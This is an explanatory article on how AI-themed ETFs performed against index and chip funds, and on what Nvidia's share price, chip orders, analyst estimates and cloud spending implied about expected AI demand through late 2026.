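People who bought these funds because they expected AI to advance were right about AI, but many earned less than they would have in an ordinary index fund. According to ETF.com's *Why AI ETFs Haven't Taken Off* (2026), Global X's AI and technology fund, AIQ, gained 73% over the five years to late February 2026, and its robotics and AI fund, BOTZ, gained 16%. VOO, which tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies, gained 90% over the same period.

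AI-themed ETFs held only $36 billion at that point, compared with $870 billion in VOO alone. Most of the money exposed to AI is in index funds and chip funds, which already own the companies that have gained most. The themed funds are still worth studying because they show how much of the return an investor can miss despite being right about AI.

### From robots to chatbots

The early funds offered investment in AI mainly through robotics companies. ROBO, which tracks an index of robotics and automation companies, opened in October 2013. ARK followed in the autumn of 2014 with ARKQ, for autonomous technology and robotics, and ARKK, its flagship, for innovative companies of many kinds. BOTZ opened in September 2016, six months after AlphaGo's victory. AIQ opened in May 2018, and a month later BlackRock launched IRBO, another robotics and AI fund.

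ChatGPT set off a second wave of fund launches. Roundhill launched a fund for generative AI (models that produce text or images) in May 2023 under the ticker CHAT, and Morningstar's *The Theme of Our Time* (2025) counts a record 28 new AI funds worldwide in 2024. BlackRock dropped robotics from IRBO's purpose in August 2024 and changed the fund's ticker to ARTY. Two months later it launched BAI, which was the largest AI-themed ETF by February 2026, with $9.2 billion in assets.

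| Ticker | Launched | Theme | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROBO | October 2013 | Robotics and automation | Close to equal |
| ARKQ | September 2014 | Autonomous technology and robotics | Managers choose |
| ARKK | October 2014 | "Disruptive innovation" | Managers choose |
| BOTZ | September 2016 | Robotics and AI | By market value, capped |
| AIQ | May 2018 | AI and technology | By market value, capped |
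| IRBO, now ARTY | June 2018 | Robotics and AI, then AI | Equal, then by market value |
| CHAT | May 2023 | Generative AI | Managers choose |
| BAI | October 2024 | AI | Managers choose |

Funds with nearly the same label bought very different shares. The two largest AI ETFs in May 2023, BOTZ and IRBO, both had robotics and AI in their names, but *Are AI ETFs Worth the Hype?* (Almahasneh, 2023) found that they shared only 12 holdings. Two years later, Morningstar compared the largest American AI fund with the largest European one and found three companies in the top ten holdings of both.

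Investors who bought BOTZ for exposure to AI mostly got shares in makers of factory and hospital equipment. Global X listed the fund's largest holdings in spring 2025 as Keyence, a Japanese maker of industrial sensors, followed by Nvidia, the Swiss engineering group ABB, the surgical-robot company Intuitive Surgical and the Japanese robot maker Fanuc. Each made up between 7.5% and 9% of the fund, and about a third of the fund's money was in Japan.

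### How a story becomes a portfolio

The provider starts by defining the theme. For BOTZ, it is companies that could benefit from wider use of robots and AI, including industrial robots and autonomous vehicles. That was sensible in 2016, when self-driving cars looked close and few people expected language models to matter commercially, but the largest profits came from data centers. *Why Robo Global Robotics & Automation ETF (ROBO) Is a Top ETF* (Bleeker, 2026) attributes robotics shares' lag behind the AI winners to robot makers' reliance on carmakers and other customers whose spending rises and falls with the economy. An investor could therefore be right about AI and still lose because the provider had chosen the wrong industry.

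Someone must then decide which companies count as AI companies. According to TradingView, a market-data site, the selection for AIQ is a judgment based on company filings, products and official statements. The boundary is hard to draw because, as Morningstar points out, an AI stock could be a chip designer, a company that cools data centers or a supermarket chain that analyzes its customers' shopping. Nvidia fits almost any theme. *How to Lose Money on the World's Most Popular Investment Theme* (Mackintosh, 2024) found it in funds for vegans, for climate action and for "God-fearing, flag-waving conservatives". OpenAI and Anthropic were both still private in February 2026, so they had no listed shares for funds to choose.

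A fund's returns depend as much on how it weights companies as on which ones it holds. Funds exist partly to spread risk, so many hold equal amounts of every share or cap the largest positions. Such funds capture little of the theme's gains when most of them come from one company. Mackintosh found that by September 2024 some AI funds had a smaller percentage of their assets in Nvidia than the S&P 500's weighting. First Trust's AI and robotics fund had 0.8% in Nvidia, about half as much as it had in BlackBerry.

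| Fund or index | Share in Nvidia | Date |
|---|---|---|
| First Trust's AI and robotics fund | 0.8% | September 2024 |
| WisdomTree's AI fund (equal weights) | 3% | September 2024 |
| AIQ | Capped at 3% at each reset | September 2024 |
| S&P 500 | More than 6% | September 2024 |
| BOTZ | Capped at 8% at each reset | September 2024 |
| SOXX, a chip fund | 6.2% | December 2026 |
| SMH, a chip fund | 17.2% | December 2026 |

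Jay Jacobs, who runs BlackRock's thematic ETFs in the United States, told Mackintosh that equal weights suited IRBO while it held many robotics companies that didn't compete with each other. He said weighting by market value suits a winner-takes-all field such as generative AI. This is a reasonable argument, but BlackRock acted on it only in August 2024, after Nvidia had already made much of its gain.

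A cap reduces a fund's gains from a soaring share mostly through rebalancing, the regular resetting of weights, which AIQ does twice a year. Suppose a fund worth $100 puts $8 into one share that rises thirteenfold over five years, roughly what Nvidia did in the five years to autumn 2025, and $92 into others whose prices don't change. If the manager never trades, the $8 becomes $104 and the fund ends at $196. If the share rises steadily and the manager sells it back down to 8% every six months, the fund gains about 2.3% per half-year and ends at only $126. With a 3% position, the fund ends at $136 without rebalancing and $109 with it.

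Nvidia's actual path was bumpier than this. Its shares lost half their value in 2022, and a manager resetting weights that year would have bought more of them near the bottom, so resetting cost less. Resetting also limits the fund's losses if the winner collapses. But a fund that regularly sells whatever has risen most will find it hard to capture the gain when a single company produces most of it.

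BOTZ charges a fee of 0.68% a year. From its launch to the end of March 2025 it gained 98.0%, while the index it follows gained 104.3%. The S&P 500 roughly tripled over the same period, counting dividends. The fund's costs therefore explain about six percentage points of its shortfall of around a hundred against the S&P 500.

### Returns against plain benchmarks

Funds sold as AI investments can be compared with two other kinds of fund over the five years to late February 2026. QQQ tracks the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies, mostly in technology. SMH and SOXX hold chip companies. Neither is sold as an AI fund, but *Why AI ETFs Haven't Taken Off* argues that they have become AI funds in practice.

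| Fund | Holds | Gain over five years |
|---|---|---|
| SMH | Chip companies | 242% |
| SOXX | Chip companies | 159% |
| QQQ | Nasdaq 100 | 94% |
| VOO | S&P 500 | 90% |
| AIQ | AI and technology | 73% |
| BOTZ | Robotics and AI | 16% |

The period begins near the top of the technology boom that followed the first Covid lockdowns, which makes thematic funds look worse. AIQ looks better when measured from its launch on 16 May 2018. By 4 December 2026 it had returned 285% with dividends reinvested, or 17.1% a year, according to Total Real Returns. Based on index levels and typical dividends, the S&P 500 returned roughly 200% over the same dates and the Nasdaq 100 roughly 300%. AIQ therefore beat the broad market and nearly matched a cheap Nasdaq 100 fund.

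That figure includes the fall in chip shares during the autumn of 2026. On 4 December AIQ was 19.7% below its high of 2 June, while the main chip index was about 36% below its June record (Ehsan 2026, *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*). AIQ's small positions, which had held it back during the rise, softened the fall. Two weeks earlier, on 20 November, the chip index had lost nearly 11% in a day, and AIQ was 27.9% below its June high after inflation and down for the year. By 4 December it was up 10.7% for the year, before inflation.

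Three-year returns for BOTZ can depend heavily on the dates chosen. Global X reported a loss of 0.8% a year for the three years to the end of March 2025. For the three years to the end of April 2025, the return was a gain of 6.2% a year, even though the fund rose by less than 1% that month. The returns differed because the later period excluded April 2022, when BOTZ lost about 18%.

### How much came from selection and how much from weighting

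The gap between BOTZ and SMH can be split roughly in two, using SOXX as a stepping stone. BOTZ and SOXX own mostly different companies, so the difference between them mainly reflects selection. SOXX and SMH own many of the same chip companies in different proportions, so the difference between those two mainly reflects weighting. An investor with $100 in each fund would have ended the five years as follows:

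- BOTZ: $116
- SOXX: $259, which is $143 more for holding chip companies
- SMH: $342, which is a further $83 for holding larger positions in the biggest winners

By this count, selection explains 63% of the $226 gap and weighting 37%. Because gains compound, the gap can also be measured in ratios. SOXX's final value was 2.23 times BOTZ's, and SMH's was 1.32 times SOXX's. On a logarithmic scale, which lets the two ratios be added, selection explains about 74%. BOTZ's fee accounts for only about $4, since without it the $100 would have become roughly $120.

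This split is approximate. SMH has 26 holdings and SOXX has 34, so some of the $83 comes from stock selection. Their weights also changed over the five years. In the first week of December 2026 the weighting effect reversed, with SOXX rising 2.6% and SMH 0.2%, which Ehsan attributes to SMH's much larger position in Nvidia.

Using SMH as the benchmark also relies on hindsight, because nobody in 2016 or 2021 could be sure that chip companies would do so much better than robot makers or software companies. VOO is a fairer benchmark, and BOTZ trailed it by 74 points. Holding too little Nvidia can't explain that gap, since Nvidia was only about 1% of the S&P 500 in early 2021 and BOTZ could hold up to 8%. The other companies in BOTZ must have done much worse than the average large American company. BOTZ trailed mainly because of the companies it held, which were chosen on the view that robots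 were the center of AI.

AIQ trailed QQQ by 21 points, although both funds hold many large technology companies. QQQ charges about 0.2% a year, so AIQ's higher fee accounts for perhaps four of those points. AIQ's low cap on the weight of the largest companies probably explains much of the rest, since a few very large companies produced most of the Nasdaq 100's gains.

For *The Investment Themes That Are Outperforming AI* (2025), Morningstar built indexes from the shares that thematic funds most often hold. Over five years, its robotics and transport-technology indexes both beat its AI index because they had put more weight on Nvidia, whose shares rose by more than 1,200%. A robotics fund could therefore have an excellent return or a poor one, depending on how much Nvidia it held.

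### Launches that follow the boom

A fund can also perform poorly because it launches after prices have already risen. Ben-David, Franzoni and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Competition for Attention in the ETF Space*, using 1,007 ETFs that held American shares between 1993 and 2019. They classed 508 as broad-based and 499 as specialized, meaning they followed a single industry or theme. Broad funds compete mainly on low fees, while specialized funds charge more and attract buyers with a story about what they invest in. In 2019 the specialized funds managed 18% of the money and earned about 35% of the fees.

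For each month from 2000 to 2019, the researchers combined all the specialized ETFs launched in the previous five years into one portfolio, giving larger funds more weight. They then asked how much of its return they could explain by ordinary exposures:

return above the safe rate = α + b₁ × market + b₂ × size + b₃ × value + b₄ × momentum + error

The four named terms are the returns from holding the market as a whole, small companies instead of large ones, cheap shares instead of expensive ones, and recent winners instead of recent losers. The b values measure how strongly the funds' returns moved with each term. Alpha (α) is the remainder, which is what investors gained or lost compared with a simple mix of those exposures.

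Alpha for the young specialized funds was −0.49% a month, or about −6% a year. Over a fund's first five years, this added up to a risk-adjusted loss of about 30%. Before adjusting for risk, these funds on average earned no more than cash. Young broad-based funds and specialized funds more than five years old had alphas close to zero.

Fees were a small part of this, because specialized funds charged only about 0.15 percentage points more a year than broad ones. The indexes behind the funds, which have no fees, also outperformed before the launch and gave back the gains afterward. The shares that went into specialized funds had been beating the market by about 1% a month, were attracting unusually favorable news coverage, and sold for about 30 times sales on average, compared with 9 times for shares in broad funds. After the launch, analysts cut their long-term growth forecasts for the companies.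 Ben-David and colleagues conclude that providers launch funds for whatever investors are excited about, usually after the excitement has already pushed up the price.

A more charitable explanation is that investors accept low returns because specialized funds insure them against some risk. If so, investors should keep the funds after a bad year. But money left specialized funds faster when returns were poor, and 30% of the specialized funds had closed by the end of 2019, compared with 17% of the broad funds.

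The result has limits when applied to AI. Only 95 of the 499 specialized funds were thematic, and the others followed single industries. The sample excludes actively managed ETFs, including ARK's, and ends before the AI boom. The size of the loss also depends on the model of risk, falling to about 4% a year when the model includes measures of profitability and investment. This is an example of the joint hypothesis problem, although the loss remains large under every model tested. An earlier study by Brightman, Li and Liu found roughly flat returns after launch, but it counted only funds that survived for three years, which leaves out many of the worst performers.

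### Money that follows prices

Investors add to the timing problem by buying funds that have just done well. Nvidia's shares jumped 27% between 22 and 26 May 2023, after the company raised its sales forecast. Over the same days, according to Almahasneh, investors responded to the news by putting about $232 million into American AI ETFs, or about 7% of the $3.28 billion these funds held at the end of the month. Ben-David and colleagues found the same tendency across specialized funds, where inflows followed past returns and depended little on fees.

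Morningstar's *Global Thematic Fund Landscape 2025* (Lamont, 2025) reports that assets in thematic funds worldwide grew 175% over 2020 and 2021, then fell 45% over the next two years. These figures combine market movements with deposits and withdrawals, so they don't measure investors' timing exactly. ARK's share of American thematic ETFs fell back from roughly a third in 2021 to around 20%.

ARKK gained about 150% in 2020, lost 23% in 2021 and 67% in 2022, and gained 68% in 2023. An investment of $100 at the start of 2020 was worth less than $110 four years later, compared with about $158 in the S&P 500. The same amount invested at the start of 2021, after the 2020 gain, was worth little more than $40 by the end of 2023. Many of ARK's customers had returns closer to the second result, because most of the money came in during the boom.

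ARKK also missed Nvidia's later gains. ARK had published a correct forecast about Nvidia's chips, but ARKK sold its last Nvidia shares in January 2023, about six weeks after ChatGPT's release. Other ARK funds kept some Nvidia shares.

Across all themes, Lamont puts the chance of picking a thematic fund that both survives and beats global shares over longer periods at less than 10%. A fund that closes returns its remaining money, so its investors don't necessarily lose everything, but they can't keep holding it until the theme pays off. Mackintosh recalls that few of the internet funds of the late 1990s lasted long enough to benefit from the internet's success a decade later. The oldest thematic fund he found began in 1948 as the Television Fund and changed its name at least four times. It has trailed the market since at least 1973, although television, electronics and computing all flourished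 during that time.

### The case for the funds

Some AI funds have beaten the market. BAI gained 43% between its launch in October 2024 and late February 2026, against 24% for QQQ and 20% for VOO, though SMH gained 64%. The launch-timing study would lead an investor to expect BAI to lag the market, but it did the opposite over its first sixteen months. AIQ has also beaten the market since 2018. Morningstar calculated in June 2025 that its index of the most widely held AI shares had beaten global shares by 35% since ChatGPT's launch. However, Morningstar introduced that index only in 2024 and filled in the earlier years from old fund holdings. The index's return also excludes fees, so actual investors did somewhat worse.

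Some investors who bought AI shares after large gains still did well. Almahasneh warned in June 2023 that Nvidia's shares cost about 203 times its annual earnings and that the company would have to earn 13% more to justify that week's rise. Nvidia's profit for the fiscal year ending in January 2024 was nearly seven times the previous year's. An investor who bought a fund with a lot of Nvidia in May 2023 did very well, while one who bought ARKK in early 2021 did very badly. Both were following the crowd after recent gains, and they could not have predicted the difference from price charts alone.

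A defender could add that thematic funds were sold as long-term investments and that gains from robotics may come later than gains from chips. Bleeker recommends ROBO for that reason, as a way to invest in AI's next stage after the data center boom. Investors in humanoid robots are making a similar bet. If they are right, a fund like BOTZ could recover much of its shortfall, but a buyer from 2016 would have waited more than a decade, and the fund would have had to keep its original purpose. IRBO's investors lost that chance in 2024, when BlackRock turned their robotics fund into an AI fund.

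## What chip shares, chip orders and analysts' estimates implied

Many AI funds missed the decade's largest gain because they owned too little Nvidia. Investors who bought Nvidia had to judge how many AI chips the world would buy, so its share price is the most direct evidence of what they expected. Nvidia designs graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. Its main customers were video gamers until researchers found that GPUs were also good at training neural networks. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, data centers accounted for about 93% of its sales (Blackwood 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*).

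The share prices below are adjusted for later splits. Nvidia's financial year ends in late January, so each row uses the financial year that ended a few weeks after its date. The last row instead uses four times the figure for the quarter ending in October 2026.

| Date | Share price | Market value | Annual revenue | Annual profit | Price-to-earnings ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2016 | $0.82 | $18 billion | $5.0 billion | $0.6 billion | 29 |
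| End of 2019 | $5.88 | $144 billion | $10.9 billion | $2.8 billion | 51 |
| End of 2022 | $14.61 | $370 billion | $27.0 billion | $4.4 billion | 85 |
| End of 2024 | $134.29 | $3.29 trillion | $130.5 billion | $72.9 billion | 45 |
| 13 November 2026 | $162.85 | $3.9 trillion | $463 billion | $261 billion | 15 |

Between the end of 2022 and November 2026, the share price rose elevenfold while profit grew about sixtyfold. The price-to-earnings ratio (market value divided by annual profit) therefore fell from about 85 to 15.

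### Running a valuation backwards

An ordinary valuation starts with a forecast of profits and works out a price. A backward valuation starts with the price and works out the revenue that would justify it:

revenue needed in year T = market value × (1 + required return)^T ÷ (profit margin × final price-to-earnings ratio)

At the end of 2019, Nvidia was worth $144 billion. Investors who wanted 10% a year needed it to be worth 144 × 1.1⁵, or $232 billion, five years later. If the shares then sold for 23 times annual profit, profit had to reach $10.1 billion. At a 25% profit margin, that required about $40 billion in revenue. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia's revenue was $130.5 billion, and its profit was seven times the amount needed.

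The 10% return and the ratio of 23 come from a similar exercise in Tully (2023), *Nvidia's A.I.-fueled profit beat has investors cheering*. The next table uses margins that a fairly optimistic buyer might have assumed on each date. They rise because Nvidia's margin rose from 12% in the year to January 2016 to 56% in the year to January 2025.

| Date of price | Assumed margin | Revenue needed | Fiscal year ending | Growth needed | Actual revenue |
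|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2016 | 20% | $6.3 billion | January 2021 | 5% a year | $16.7 billion |
| End of 2019 | 25% | $40 billion | January 2025 | 30% a year | $130.5 billion |
| End of 2022 | 30% | $86 billion | January 2028 | 26% a year | Not due; $216 billion by January 2026 |
| End of 2024 | 50% | $461 billion | January 2030 | 29% a year | Not due; heading for over $400 billion by January 2027 |

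In early 2016, two months before AlphaGo's victory, Nvidia's share price could be justified without an AI boom. Measured over ten years instead of five, it required annual revenue of about $10 billion by January 2026. Actual revenue was more than twenty times that.

By the end of 2019, Nvidia's share price already reflected expectations of rapid growth, even though the company's revenue had just fallen by 7%. Investors were right that revenue would grow, but wrong by a factor of three about how much. At the end of 2022, a month after ChatGPT's release, the share price implied revenue of $86 billion a year by January 2028. Nvidia sold more than that in the quarter to October 2026 alone.

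A price averages over possible futures, so none of these figures has to be anyone's central forecast. In 2019, a buyer who saw a one-in-five chance of $130 billion and otherwise expected $18 billion would also have reached about $40 billion.

### How far the assumptions move the answer

The price at the end of 2024 supports a wide range of implied revenues, depending on what an investor assumes.

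| Assumptions for the end of 2024 | Revenue needed by January 2030 |
|---|---|
| 10% return, 50% margin, final ratio of 23 | $461 billion |
| Same, but 8% return | $420 billion |
| Same, but 15% return | $575 billion |
| Same, but 30% margin | $768 billion |
| Same, but final ratio of 15 | $706 billion |
| Same, but final ratio of 30 | $353 billion |
| 8% return, 55% margin, final ratio of 30 | $293 billion |
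| 12% return, 30% margin, final ratio of 18 | $1,074 billion |

The highest revenue in this range is almost four times the lowest, and none of the assumptions is absurd. Professional valuations vary as much. According to The Information, HOLT, a model at the bank UBS, valued Nvidia at about $22 trillion when its market value was $4.46 trillion.

The formula also ignores dividends and share buybacks, which give investors part of their return in cash. Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the quarter to October 2026, an annual rate of nearly 3% of its market value. Counting that cash would reduce the revenue needed to justify the November 2026 price by about an eighth.

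Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, uses a version that doesn't require a guess at the final ratio. In *Market Cap Thresholds and Breakeven Revenues*, slides from late 2025, he asks what revenue would support a given price if the company had already settled into slow, steady growth. His numbers fit this formula:

revenue = market value × (r − g) ÷ [margin × (1 + g) × (1 − g ÷ return on equity)]

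Here r is the required return, g is long-run growth, and the last bracket allows for the profit a company must reinvest to grow. With r at 9%, g at 4%, a margin of 53% and a return on equity of 64%, Nvidia would need revenue of $483 billion to justify a value of $5 trillion. If it takes five years to reach the required revenue and pays out 2% of its value in cash each year, its value must grow by 7% a year to provide the 9% return, which raises the required revenue to $678 billion.

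After Nvidia's market value fell to $4.3 trillion, Damodaran put the requirement at about $590 billion by 2030. He considered this plausible but not probable, because he expected competitors to cut into Nvidia's growth and margins. In August 2026 Nvidia forecast 70% growth for the fiscal year ending in January 2028, which implies revenue of $690 billion to $700 billion, according to *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast* (Gerut, 2026).

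A company's share price can also be used to estimate how much revenue its customers would need. Todd (2024), in *The market plausibly expects AI software to create trillions of dollars*, calculated in May 2024 that Nvidia's share price implied AI chip sales of about $200 billion a year by 2027. Other hardware and electricity would add 80% to the cost of the chips, and staff at the software companies using them would add 40% to that total. AI software would therefore need revenue of about $500 billion a year to break even and $800 billion to make normal profits.

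Readers of the essay objected that a share price doesn't imply a particular amount of revenue or when it will arrive. They said Todd's figures were consistent with the price, but so were slower growth over a longer period and faster growth at a lower margin. Todd agreed that other scenarios would fit and softened his wording. He still thought his broad conclusion held under reasonable changes to the inputs, since Nvidia's margin was already so high that a lower one would require even more sales.

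For November 2026, the same calculation implies that Nvidia's $3.9 trillion value required revenue of about $550 billion in late 2031, assuming a 10% annual return, a 50% margin and a final price-earnings ratio of 23. Nvidia expects to pass that level by January 2028, almost four years earlier. If revenue reached $695 billion and then stopped growing, Nvidia's margin could fall to 40% and the investor would still earn 10% a year.

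Investors may therefore doubt the company's forecast, or believe it and expect sales to fall afterward. They may also require a return of more than 10% a year to hold the shares. If revenue stays at $695 billion and the margin at 50%, shares bought at today's price would return about 15% a year. Most of these explanations involve some doubt that chip spending will stay at its current level, which is very different from the doubt investors had in 2016.

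### Investors who sold early

SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, bought nearly 5% of Nvidia in 2017 and sold the whole stake in January 2019 for less than $4 billion. That stake would be worth about $190 billion at the November 2026 price. The sale was defensible at the time, because Nvidia's shares had roughly halved in a few months and its sales were falling. SoftBank later bought back in and sold again in October 2025 at about $182 a share, partly to pay for its investment in OpenAI. The second sale looks fine so far, since the shares were cheaper a year later.

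Several published valuations in 2023 implied that Nvidia's shares were overpriced. In February, the University of Iowa's student-run fund rated them a "sell", with a target just below the market price (Szabo 2023, *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA)*). The shares have since risen about sevenfold.

In August 2023 Tully calculated that Nvidia, then worth $1.19 trillion, would have to earn $104 billion a year by mid-2030 to return 10% a year to people who bought its shares then. No American company had ever earned that much, and he wrote that the required growth "appears unachievable". Nvidia earned $125 billion in the six months to October 2026. Tully also quoted David Trainer of the research firm New Constructs, who thought nobody should buy until the shares had fallen by about 80%. Fortune (2024) wrote that, before the results of February 2024, the task had looked as if it could become "highly challenging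 but plausible" if profits kept rising and the valuation stopped climbing, but the shares soared again.

Damodaran's 2023 valuation of Nvidia is the most instructive because his assumptions were generous. The Irish Times (2023) reports that he allowed for a tenfold rise in revenue and profit margins near 40%, and still valued the shares at about $240 when they were trading at $420. He had owned them since 2018 and sold half. According to Longport's *After holding it for five years, what did the "valuation master" see*, he started from an AI chip market worth $25 billion a year and took $350 billion a year within ten years as the most optimistic forecast. By October 2026, Nvidia's data-center sales alone were running at $430 billion a year.

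Tully and Damodaran did the arithmetic correctly, but their valuations failed because they capped profits or the size of the market based on the largest companies and most hopeful forecasts of 2023. An investor can use their method to work out how much revenue a share price requires, but judging whether that revenue is possible requires a separate forecast of AI, which Tully and Damodaran got wrong.

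### Analysts' estimates against results

Brokers' analysts forecast companies' revenue, and investors treat the average forecast, called the consensus estimate, as the standard expectation. These estimates are easier to check against results than share prices are, because each covers a stated period and can be interpreted without assumptions about risk.

The largest surprise came on 24 May 2023. Analysts expected Nvidia's revenue in the following quarter to be about $7.2 billion. The company forecast $11 billion, according to Valutico, and actual revenue was $13.5 billion.

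| Quarter ending | Estimate just before the report | Result | Result above estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | $11.2 billion | $13.5 billion | 20% |
| October 2024 | $33.2 billion | $35.1 billion | 6% |
| July 2025 | $46.1 billion | $46.7 billion | 1% |
| October 2025 | $54.9 billion | $57.0 billion | 4% |
| July 2026 | $92.2 billion | $96.2 billion | 4% |
| October 2026 | $109.3 billion | $115.8 billion | 6% |

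All the errors in the table are in the same direction. They shrank until the middle of 2025, then grew again as Nvidia's growth sped up. Its revenue in the quarter to October 2025 was 62% higher than a year before, according to Boardroom Alpha's *CFO Commentary on Third Quarter Fiscal 2026 Results*, and a year later the growth rate was 103%.

Before 2023, forecasts of Nvidia's revenue erred in both directions. In November 2018, analysts expected about $3.4 billion for the next quarter, but Nvidia forecast $2.7 billion and then took in only $2.2 billion. In August 2022, it announced quarterly revenue of $6.7 billion after forecasting $8.1 billion. Both times, demand for gaming chips had collapsed, partly because cryptocurrency miners stopped buying them. Analysts underestimated AI in particular, rather than being consistently pessimistic.

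Errors of a few percent also mean less than they seem to, because analysts rely on companies' own forecasts, and companies prefer forecasts they can beat. EconoTimes' *Nvidia's $109.3 Billion Revenue Estimate Tops Forecast Midpoint* (2026) reports that analysts' revenue estimate for the October 2026 quarter was within Nvidia's forecast range of $105.8 billion to $110.2 billion. Actual revenue was well above the top of that range.

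Investors know about this habit and often expect more than the published estimate. Gerut reports that before the August 2026 results, unofficial expectations for the next quarter ran from $105 billion to $108 billion, while the published consensus was $105.4 billion. The shares rose only 2.3% after the November report beat the consensus by 6% (Phillips, 2026, *Nvidia's First Report Without Jensen Huang*), perhaps because investors had already expected more than the consensus.

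Forecasts more than a year ahead are a better test because the company's own guidance doesn't extend that far. A reader who replied to Todd in May 2024 put the consensus revenue forecast at $110 billion for the fiscal year ending in January 2025 and $138 billion for the following one. Actual revenue was 19% higher than forecast in the first year and 56% higher in the second. The reader had also warned that analysts tend to be too optimistic.

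In August 2026 analysts expected Nvidia's revenue to grow 44% in the fiscal year ending in January 2028, while the company forecast 70% (Kyal 2026, *Nvidia postQ*). The difference is more than $100 billion. Jensen Huang, then the chief executive, said that demand was growing faster than 70% and that supply was limiting growth. Analysts have repeatedly expected growth to slow soon, as ARK did when it forecast accelerator sales.

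### Orders as forecasts backed by money

Chip orders and building plans are a stronger sign of what people in the industry believe than analysts' estimates are, because a company that orders too many chips loses money, while an analyst who is wrong about chip sales loses some reputation. Orders and plans can still be wrong.

Nvidia doesn't own factories, so it has to reserve components and manufacturing capacity long before it sells a finished product. Its supply commitments rose 40% in the quarter to October 2026, from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Revenue rose 20% in the same quarter.

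The figure gives a rough idea of the sales Nvidia is preparing for. Nvidia expects a gross margin of 71% to 72% next quarter, so products it sells for $100 would cost about $28.50 to make. At that rate, $390 billion of supplies would support about $1.4 trillion of sales, or two years of sales at the level Nvidia forecasts for the year to January 2028. Sriram's *Token King* reports a similar number from Huang, who in spring 2026 expected at least $1 trillion of sales from the two latest generations of AI chips through 2027, double his earlier forecast.

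Some of the increase comes from higher component prices. Commitments for memory chips had reached $160 billion by August, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*, and memory had become much more expensive. Nvidia has also ordered too much before, and in 2022 it wrote off about $1.3 billion, mostly on inventory it no longer expected to sell.

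Some of the demand depends on Nvidia's own money. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, puts Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion, so about $150 billion is for something other than supplies. As of August, Nvidia had guaranteed up to $108.5 billion of other companies' obligations, mostly for a data center campus in Ohio that will rent computing power to OpenAI. Fortune (2025) describes a deal in which Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, which buys Nvidia's chips. Critics call such arrangements circular financing. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, replied that the AI laboratories have fast-growing customers of their own and that their shortage of computing is what limits them. Even if she is right, an order that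 Nvidia helped to pay for is weaker evidence of outside demand.

Investment in chip factories depends on longer-term forecasts. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all of Nvidia's AI chips, needs two to three years to build a factory and then uses it for a decade or more. Although TSMC had the best information about chip orders, it did not build ahead of the AI boom. It cut its capital spending from $36 billion in 2022 to about $30 billion in both 2023 and 2024, the first two years of the boom. Spending then rose to $41 billion in 2025, and in January 2026 TSMC planned $52 billion to $56 billion for the year. This spending isn't a pure forecast about AI, because TSMC also makes chips for phones and personal computers, which were selling badly in 2023.

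Hourly GPU rents respond much faster because they depend on how scarce chips are now. Rents for Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, fell from as much as $8 an hour that year to below $3 by late 2024, even though Nvidia's sales were more than doubling. New supply had arrived while demand kept growing, so a falling rent doesn't prove that demand is falling.

Rents matter most to the owners of data centers, who have to recover the cost of each chip before it wears out or becomes obsolete. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) gives a condition for this:

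AI revenue in a year ≥ capital spending ÷ useful life + running costs + cost of capital × capital invested

Suppose a GPU and its share of the building cost $50,000, running costs are $4,000 a year and investors require a 15% return. If the chip lasts four years, the owner needs $24,000 a year in rent. At $3.33 an hour, a rate that SpaceX used in its 2026 share-listing documents, the owner must rent the chip out 82% of the time. If it lasts six years, 68% is enough. At $2.50 an hour and with a four-year life, the owner falls short of the 15% return even if the chip is never idle.

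| Signal | What it reveals | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPU rental price | How scarce computing is | Now |
| Nvidia's forecast for next quarter | Orders already placed | Three months |
| Nvidia's supply commitments | The sales Nvidia is preparing for | About two years |
| Capital spending by cloud companies | Demand they expect for computing | One or two years of plans, four to six years to pay back |
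| Chip-factory investment | Demand for all advanced chips | Two to three years to build, then a decade of use |

### Spending by the cloud companies

The hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud data centers, buy more than half of Nvidia's data-center products. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent $31 billion on capital projects a decade ago and $359 billion in 2025, and planned to spend about $650 billion in 2026, according to Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026).

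Analysts also underestimated these figures. Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025) found that at the start of both 2024 and 2025 the consensus forecast was for spending to grow by about 20%, but it grew by more than 50% in both years. For 2026 the consensus was $465 billion in the autumn of 2025 and $527 billion by December. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) put it at about $800 billion in August 2026. The autumn 2025 consensus was about two-fifths below that.

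These errors and the errors about Nvidia are largely the same mistake and shouldn't be counted twice, since the hyperscalers' spending is Nvidia's revenue. Analysts may be repeating it for later years. The investment manager Westwood observed in a sector outlook that analysts had raised their estimates for 2026 to 2028 by a larger percentage than those for 2029 and 2030. Analysts are again forecasting a slowdown that begins just beyond the period companies have described.

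Goldman Sachs calculated that by December 2025 the average AI infrastructure share had returned 44% that year, while analysts had raised their forecasts of those companies' earnings two years ahead by only 9%. Either investors expected higher earnings than the analysts did or they accepted a lower return. The later rise in spending favors the first explanation.

*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) measured how exposed each company's share price was to AI in September 2025, then compared the companies' capital spending over the next three quarters. Among companies with the same capital spending the year before, those whose exposure was one standard deviation higher spent about 9.6% more. The link with research spending was much weaker. Share prices therefore contained information about which companies would invest, although much of it may have come from plans the companies had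 already announced.

### What the spending implies about economic growth

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, use the spending to make a forecast for the whole economy. They reason that companies would not invest this much unless they expected the equipment to be far more productive than before, so they infer the size of the expected improvement from the size of the investment, a method they call revealed preference.

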